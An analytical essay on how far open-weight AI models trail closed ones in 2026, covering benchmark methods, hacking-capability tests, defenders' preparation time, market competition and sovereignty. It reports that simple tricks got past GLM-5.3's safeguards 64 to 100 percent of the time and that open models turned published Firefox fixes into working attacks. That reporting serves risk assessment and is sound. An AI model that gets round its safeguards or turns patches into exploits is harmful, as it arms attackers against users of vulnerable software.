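Export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for much of the 1990s. Restrictions on AI models have so far held for only months, because another developer soon publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities.

The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. It limits how long defenders have to prepare and how long the restricted model's owner can use the model to widen its lead over competitors.

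### Matching scores

Most estimates compare test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored as well and the publication of the open model's weights. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had a matching score. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

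Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over time. It estimates that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the test scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. The average lag would be six months under a stricter rule that requires the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than that of the closed model's.

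An open model that matches an older closed model can also be far behind the newest one. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. When closed models improve quickly, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability.

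### Fitting trends

The other method fits a trend line to each group of models and measures the distance between the lines. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. If closed models handle tasks *r* times as long as open ones do, and their task length doubles every *T* months, then

lag = T × log₂(r)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, a gap of about 0.8 doublings. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models are about 4.4 months behind. Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would reach the closed models' present level in about 3.1 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

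Extrapolations like this are easy to get wrong. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* extended the trend in one index and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Doubleword had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found that the lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The exception was coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

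### Why the measurements can mislead

*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch also thinks its figures may understate the lag for this reason.

A narrow set of tests can mislead even when developers haven't tuned their models to it. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. R1 was therefore further behind in usefulness than in test scores.

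Outsiders can't score a company's private models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research has a longer head start than the published lags, and this matters for the concentration of power because its competitors can't see how far behind they are.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Two groups have separately measured the lag in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it had fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

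In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch's index of hacking ability to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Part of that lag had built up since Z.ai introduced the model in August.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
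| 2026 | International AI Safety Report | general ability, citing Epoch | 6–12 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | hacking, models from 2025 | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | hacking, models from 2026 | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | length of tasks, fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | hacking | 6–7 months |
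| December 2026 | Raschka | general ability | 93 days |

The International AI Safety Report gives the highest figure, but it may apply to small models rather than to the best open-weight ones. Zhang traces the figure to a 2025 study by Somala and Emberson. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 study by the two, which found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. The best open-weight models are far too large for that, so they should catch up sooner. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that research from before 2026 sometimes put even the leading open models 6 to 12 months behind.

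The estimates published since May put open-weight models three to six months behind in general ability and four to seven months behind in hacking. The lag may not be longer for hacking with every model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and only four months behind in hacking. A longer lag for hacking would make it easier to restrict dangerous abilities without entrenching the leading firms, because competitors would catch up commercially before attackers got the most dangerous tools.

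### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot chose a modified MIT licence, Forkast (2026) reported. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell what it covers. At one byte per weight, the model is 2.8 terabytes, so running it requires specialised servers.

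Kimi K3's general results were close to the frontier. In a private test of long office projects by Artificial Analysis (2026), only Claude Fable 5 did better. Because the test was private, tuning to public benchmarks can't easily explain that result. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, with four as the minimum. He thought Moonshot had partly distilled the model from others and that it did better on benchmarks than in practice. Kimi K3's published scores also came from running it at maximum effort, which usually took far more computing than similar tests of its American competitors.

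Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking and never turned a browser flaw into a full attack in the joint British and American tests. It scored 32 percent on the browser benchmark, which also gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from this one benchmark.

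Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given to its Glasswing partners in April, was much stronger than Kimi K3. A newer version, which AISI tested in May, took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with Kimi K3's one. It also took over a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Some published comparisons make Mythos look weaker because they used an early version. Epoch AI explains that this version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one.

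Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 less than a month after Kimi K3's launch. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the open. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted access, so Epoch's scores for hacking ability are a useful second source. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 close behind Mythos Preview, with a score of 160 to its 165, while the best closed models of October score 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

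Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download a model close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic restricted it.

### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Followers can match a leading model's ability with much less computing power than the leader used to train it. On Epoch's general index, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI did, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

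A developer may not need a new base model to catch up. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been developing this series for longer than almost anyone else. He does not estimate the lag in months there.

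**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer that is behind skip some of the work. It may also explain Kimi K3's uneven results, as The Decoder suggests. The filters on closed American models block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would learn less about it. If this is the reason, filters slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as blocking individual attackers. But GLM-5.3's rapid progress suggests that a skilled enough developer can develop them another way.

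**Chip controls.** Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls are one reason for the difference, though American companies also spend far more. Building a base model takes a lot of computing power, and Zvi thought that Kimi K3 was further behind in its base model than in its post-training. Chip controls therefore probably do more to delay a developer's next base model than to stop it from improving the one it has.

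A developer can lengthen the lag by keeping its weights private. Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a hosted model. Epoch scored Muse Spark at 155, level with the best closed models of early February. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the same month as Muse Spark, scored 152, below Google's best model of November 2025. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag that April would have been about two months instead of five.

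The current lag depends heavily on Chinese developers. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and no other developer had released a comparable model, the lag could have been nearly twice as long.

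Developers can also try to publish a capable model that lacks one dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering the training data left models with much less information about dangerous biology, although OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. The ability to hack is harder to remove, since the same knowledge helps programmers write secure code.

### Time to prepare

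The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely. In her view, society uses this time to prepare, because it can't keep the capability scarce forever. AISI similarly writes about "preparation time" for defenders who can use the strongest closed models before attackers have open ones.

Here is an invented example. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws in their software every four months, and open-weight models catch up after eight months. Defenders fix 50 percent in the first four months and half of what is left in the next four, so 75 percent of the flaws are gone when attackers get the new model. In general,

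share fixed = 1 − (½)^(lag ÷ halving time)

where the halving time is how long defenders take to fix half of the remaining flaws. A hospital that waits for its suppliers and can't easily switch off its machines might need 12 months instead of four.

| Lag | Fixed by fast defenders (halving time 4 months) | Fixed by slow defenders (halving time 12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41% | 16% |
| 6 months | 65% | 29% |
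| 8 months | 75% | 37% |
| 12 months | 88% | 50% |

With lags like those measured in 2026, a slow defender would still have most of its flaws when open models caught up. Helping that defender fix flaws faster could do more good than lengthening the lag. If the hospital cut its halving time from 12 months to four, it would fix 65 percent of its flaws in six months, more than it would in a full year at its old pace.

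The example leaves out new flaws, which programmers keep introducing, and treats all flaws as equally dangerous. An attacker may need only one of the remaining 25 percent of flaws. Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

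A buffer also helps only those who can use it. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those a few closed-model companies select. Under a restriction, these groups depend on others to find flaws in their software. If they have to wait for open weights, they get the tools at the same time as attackers.

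Another closed model can also shorten the buffer. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Epoch scores GPT-5.5 at 162 for hacking, only three points below Mythos Preview. Its release weakened the buffer without ending it, because attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use the model.

### What Glasswing partners found and fixed

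Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use such a buffer. Fasano and colleagues report that its members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though that figure doesn't show how many were fixed.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published some of the clearest results on fixes. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One of the bugs was 20 years old.

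Mythos Preview was only part of the reason Mozilla found more Firefox vulnerabilities. In February, before Glasswing began, Anthropic had used the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22, more than people had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the later jump both to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. Comparing the two models using the same methods would show how much early access to Mythos added.

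Firefox is also an unusually favourable case because Mozilla has a skilled security team, controls its own code and can send updates to hundreds of millions of users. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox or in the other software that Glasswing members examined, so the share they have fixed can't be calculated the way it was in the invented example.

Fixing a flaw can temporarily put users at greater risk. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a fix before users receive it and work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment with GLM-5.3. The model turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Now that attackers can download such a model, Mozilla has to deliver its fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

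## Do open-weight models spread power or only access?

Open-weight models that attackers can use against Firefox can also replace closed models at work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate American AI, and presents open models as part of the remedy. There is fairly good evidence that open-weight models give customers a choice, but much weaker evidence that they give anyone influence over the next model.

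### How an alternative limits prices

Suppose a closed model's work is worth *V* dollars to a customer and an open-weight model's work is worth *W*. Running the open model costs *c*, and moving to it costs *s* in testing and staff time. The customer will stay with the closed model as long as its price is no higher than

c + s + (V − W)

In an invented example, a closed model's work is worth $100 to a customer and an open model's is worth $90, but the open model costs $5 to run and $3 to switch to. Switching would leave the customer $82 better off, so the closed developer can charge at most $18. Without an alternative, it could charge up to $100. If a better open model's work is worth $97, the limit falls to $11, even if no customer ever switches. Patience (2026) also writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Being able to switch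 can also help a customer refuse unwelcome contract terms. But an open model that can't do the work doesn't limit the closed developer's price or terms.

Any company with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Competition among the 16 pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. A competing closed model also limits prices, but its owner can raise its price or withdraw it.

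### What customers use and what they pay

Nagle and Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open-weight models handled about 21 percent of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but earned 4 percent of revenue. On average they cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90 percent as high on a test of graduate-level science.

Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers chose a closed model that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Switching to the open models would have saved OpenRouter's customers $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of what they spent. For the whole market, Nagle and Yue estimate savings of $24.8 billion, though their other methods give estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

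These estimates count only price and test scores. Customers may also pay for reliability or a supplier they trust, or to avoid Chinese models, and the study can't separate these reasons from the difficulty of switching. The $24.8 billion is therefore roughly what customers pay for everything the tests don't measure, and only part of it is waste. OpenRouter carried just under 1 percent of the market, and its customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other customers may use open models even less. However, the data leave out companies that run models on their own servers.

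Newer figures vary with the sample. The cloud company Vercel publishes monthly data on requests through its gateway, in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports Vercel's August figure. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 400 American business decision-makers. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks.

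| Sample | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | – | Kitson |
| American businesses | September 2026 | 19% | 4% | Menlo Ventures |
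| Databricks' business customers | November 2026 | 30.9% | – | Blake |

Low prices explain most of the difference between the two shares. In Menlo's data, a million tokens cost about $0.13 from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. If open models handle 19 percent of the tokens, their share of spending should be

(19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 4.2%

which is almost exactly what Menlo found. Open models' share of spending even fell over the year, from 6 to 4 percent, while their share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Their average price had dropped by about two thirds.

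Most customers seem to add open models without leaving closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses billing records from companies that manage their spending through Ramp. In June 2026, 5.8 percent of those that paid for AI used their spending on platforms offering many models, including open ones, up from 4.5 percent in January. Of these companies, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, compared with about $11 for all businesses that paid for AI. The measure misses companies that host models themselves, and it includes some that use these platforms only for closed models.

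### Have closed models become cheaper?

If the risk of losing customers put strong pressure on closed developers, they should have cut prices or offered cheaper models. Ramp had seen no broad price cuts by June. On Vercel's gateway, the price per token of leading closed models rose about 12 percent that month, even though open models' share of tokens had nearly tripled since April.

The average price across Vercel's gateway fell 13.6 percent in July because customers moved work to cheaper models. Vercel calculates that the average would have stayed about the same if they had kept June's mix of models. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers, up from 3.4 times in June, and the company took 65 percent of spending. These figures use list prices, so they don't reflect any private discounts.

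Open models compete most strongly for routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) mentions simple coding, summaries and customer service as tasks that don't need the best model. Anthropic took more than 80 percent of the spending on coding agents, which carry out longer, more demanding programming tasks. In July, 85 percent of OpenAI's added token volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. This growth in low-cost usage may be a response to open models, though OpenAI also competes with Google for this business.

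The first sign that open models could win better-paid work came in July. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 accounted for almost all of the growth in open models' share of spending, at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token, so an open model that can do harder work isn't necessarily very cheap.

Business spending became more concentrated. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Counting only these three companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose from 2,770 to 4,067. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives a figure of 2,086 for early 2026, presumably because it defines the market differently.

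Closed models might have cost even more without open competitors, but nobody can observe those prices directly. The data show that spending shifted towards the two leading closed developers even as the supply of open models grew.

### Did customers leave during the June shutdown?

The shutdown of Fable 5 gave customers a sudden reason to try alternatives. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked developers' shares of OpenRouter traffic before and after the 12 June order.

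| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same week, and the daily figures suggest that the release had a larger effect than the shutdown. For three days after the order, traffic to Z.ai's older model was below its usual level. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The shutdown may have made developers more willing to try the new model, but this data can't show how much.

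Anthropic's loss also shrinks from 3.1 to 1.5 percentage points when measured from the week before Fable 5 came out. Some customers may have moved to OpenAI, another closed developer. The blog's figures may be unreliable, since they show no traffic for Z.ai in early June but also show its older model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2 percent of the total.

The move towards open models had begun earlier. Open models' share on Vercel's gateway rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June, mostly because DeepSeek kept growing. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, published on 16 June, that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter in the preceding week.

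When Fable 5 returned in July, its daily volume on the gateway went back almost exactly to its earlier level. Nine in ten teams using it had not used it before, which Vercel interprets as a change of customers. A simpler explanation is that few teams had tried the model in the four days before the shutdown.

Many customers had little need to leave Anthropic after the Fable 5 shutdown. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared programmers who lost Fable 5 with others who had used Opus 4.8 throughout, and found that the stronger model made no clear difference to how many of their code changes projects accepted. Because Anthropic's next-best model was still available, the shutdown was a weak test of whether customers could do without a closed developer altogether.

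### Who makes the open models?

An open model may free a customer from one developer, but most open models that people use come from a few others. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, where several of them work. To leave out automated traffic, they counted each user once a day and, for many comparisons, only models less than a year old.

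Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 percent of open-weight model downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups adapted image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20 percent of downloads to more than 50 percent, even when adapted models are credited to the maker of the original. In 2025 concentration began to rise again. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 14 percent of downloads. China's total share was 17.1 percent, ahead of the United States with 15.8 percent.

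*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found far more concentration among about 1,500 leading language models, a sample that excludes image generators and most hobby projects. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Qwen had 942 million downloads, nearly half of the total, and Meta's Llama had 476 million. Those two families alone would give a concentration index of about 2,700, well above the threshold for high concentration. In February, 69 percent of newly adapted models were based on Qwen.

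Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. Automated systems fetch small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and Qwen has many popular models of that size. Among large models, Lambert and Brand found unusually strong demand for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

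Chinese developers also lead on other measures, but the top developer varies. Menlo's survey found that 89 percent of American businesses' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Kimi received 61 percent of the spending on open models, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11, Llama 7 and Qwen 3, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). These shares give a concentration index of about 4,100, about the same as for business spending on all models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that 44 percent of scientific papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one in 2026, and half of those used Qwen.

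A high market share gives a developer of open-weight models less power than it would give a closed developer. Moonshot AI can't raise the price of a Kimi model that another company hosts, or withdraw it, and some of what businesses spend on Kimi goes to those hosts. Moonshot's influence comes from deciding what the next model can do and whether to publish it.

### What users still don't control

The American company Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese open one, but few companies do this. 观察者网 reports that 10 percent of AI developers in Menlo's survey trained models further in 2026, up from 6 percent in 2025, and 91 percent of those developers relied on outside partners.

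Running a large model takes specialised chips, which most companies rent. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) says that three companies control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing. If customers replace a closed model with an open one on a rented server, some of their spending moves from a model developer to a cloud company. The market for models may become more competitive while the cloud companies keep or increase their power.

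Making a competing model takes even more computing power, as well as data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data fell from 79 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025.

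Brookings also argues that closed developers lock customers in, because the customers' software depends on one company's interface. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed costly changes. Switching is easier on Vercel's gateway, where it takes one line of code. Three in four of the larger customers there moved at least a tenth of their work between models in July. But those customers had already chosen a service that makes switching easy, and most of the spending on the gateway still went to closed developers.

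Open models remain a good alternative only while someone keeps publishing them. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, then six months later, in October, launched another closed model, Muse Wonder. Three days after that launch, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either. The people who use Meta's open models had no say in these decisions, and future management could reverse them.

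If all developers stopped publishing weights, existing copies would still work but would fall further behind closed models. An open model that is four months behind today would be 16 months behind after a year. The difference between *V* and *W* in the price formula would grow, so closed developers could charge more. Customers would feel this first where AI was improving fastest.

### Countries without frontier labs

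*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies and might also make AI less safe. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the shortage of computing power. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the graphics chips that advanced AI needs, and China and the United States have nearly half of these centres. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and laws.

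He argues that without open weights, these countries would have to send their data to foreign companies, turn to suppliers not bound by Western rules, or use unauthorised tools. Governments would then know less about how people used AI. He doesn't object to every restriction, and he thinks subsidised access to monitored computing could keep more people within a supervised system.

The June shutdown supports his point about dependence. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that officials can withdraw a hosted frontier model at any time without notice, and that the customer's contract usually provides no remedy. The US government could not have withdrawn a model running on foreign customers' own servers.

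His evidence that restrictions drive people to less supervised tools is more indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organisations had evidence, or suspected, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not what happens to a country when it loses access to open weights. A better test would compare similar countries before and after such a restriction, but no government has yet imposed one that would make this comparison possible.

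The effect of a restriction also depends on the size of the models it covers. Most countries that Gomes describes would run small models, while the case for restriction is strongest for the largest and most capable ones. A rule that applied only to those would leave small models available, along with every copy people had already downloaded. It would do more harm to countries that have advanced data centres but no frontier lab. Poorer countries might be affected later, because developers often distil small models from large ones.

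Small models can already be useful without a foreign supplier's continued permission. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its data and code as well as its weights. The project gives Switzerland experience in training models as well as using them, but it needed resources that many countries lack. Gomes accepts that running someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train its own.

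### Are Chinese weights a new dependence?

After the shutdown, the consultant Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would look at models from Mistral, Cohere and "capable Chinese open-source models". Price was another attraction, since a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Responses varied. South Korea was already paying for a national competition to build Korean models, while Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another.

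A country that uses a Chinese open-weight model depends less on China if it runs the model itself. If a ministry runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can switch the model off or read the ministry's requests through DeepSeek's service. But if the ministry sends its requests to DeepSeek's servers, it can lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's foreign customers did. Much of the reported use of open models runs through the developers' own servers. Vercel's shares, for example, include four Chinese developers serving their own models. Their customers could still move to another host of the same model, which Fable 5's customers couldn't do.

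Even a country with its own copy of a Chinese model relies on Chinese developers for the next model. *Sovereign by necessity* warns that countries using Chinese weights as insurance against American pressure are exposed if Beijing changes its policy, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public, so they don't suggest an immediate change.

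A country that relies on downloaded Chinese weights is therefore still dependent, but less so than one that relies on a hosted American or Chinese model. A government would have time to respond if new releases stopped, because its existing systems would keep working. It could prepare by storing the weights of several developers' models, securing enough computing power to run them and employing people who can adapt them. Few of the countries Gomes describes have enough chips to run the largest models.

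## How far do the past cases apply to frontier AI?

Lessons from the encryption controls of the 1990s may apply to open-weight models but not to hosted ones. A government that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model is in much the same position as a foreign user of PGP, the free encryption program, was then, because no American official can take the copy away. If the government rents a hosted model instead, it can lose access within hours.

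| | Encryption software, 1990s | Gain-of-function research | Hosted frontier models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creating | low: one programmer could write a strong program | a secure laboratory and trained staff | hundreds of millions of dollars | often less, but beyond most organisations |
| Cost of copying | almost nothing | methods copy freely, laboratory skill does not | customers get no copy, but distillation captures some of the ability | almost nothing, though the largest models need specialised servers |
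| Capable suppliers | hundreds of products from dozens of countries | few laboratories for the riskiest experiments | a handful of companies, the strongest American | a handful of companies, the strongest Chinese |
| Enforcement | workable against companies, hard against free software | easy where the government pays | easy to switch off, hard to apply by nationality | very hard after publication |
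| Foreign availability | high for anyone who looked | laboratories abroad with their own funding | similar abilities within months | high already |
| Protects or attacks | mainly protects its user | may help prevent a pandemic or start one | both | both, with safeguards that users can remove |
| Can release be reversed? | no | funding can stop, but nobody can recall a published method | yes, within hours | no |

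### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly made theft and spying harder, for example by protecting bank payments, although criminals and foreign armies could use it too. A frontier model helps attackers break into computers as well as helping defenders protect them. The best argument against the encryption controls was that they left ordinary people less safe. Whether that argument applies to AI depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from the models.

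Restrictions on AI can still hurt defenders, as the encryption controls did. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the June ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models also applied to cyber defenders from international partners.

### A switch that encryption never had

When officials refused an export licence for encryption software in the 1990s, they stopped a future sale, but existing customers could keep using the software they had. In June 2026, one letter ended existing customers' use of two models within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) called this a "global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Officials who control access to a hosted model therefore have more power over its users than the 1990s officials had over users of encryption software. They can also restore access quickly, so a mistaken order need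 not do years of damage.

The developer can also cut off access, and can do so more selectively. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, but also points out that firms providing access are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. By contrast, a company that sold encryption software could not cut off one criminal customer.

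Applying the switch by nationality is much harder. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that export rules depend on who receives the information and where, and that users can lie about both. A narrower rule about dangerous answers would also be hard to follow. When the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, every model gave information that arms-export rules would probably cover in at least one category of weapon. A developer that can't reliably sort users or answers can easily comply by shutting everyone out or by serving only customers on an approved list, and Anthropic did both in turn that June.

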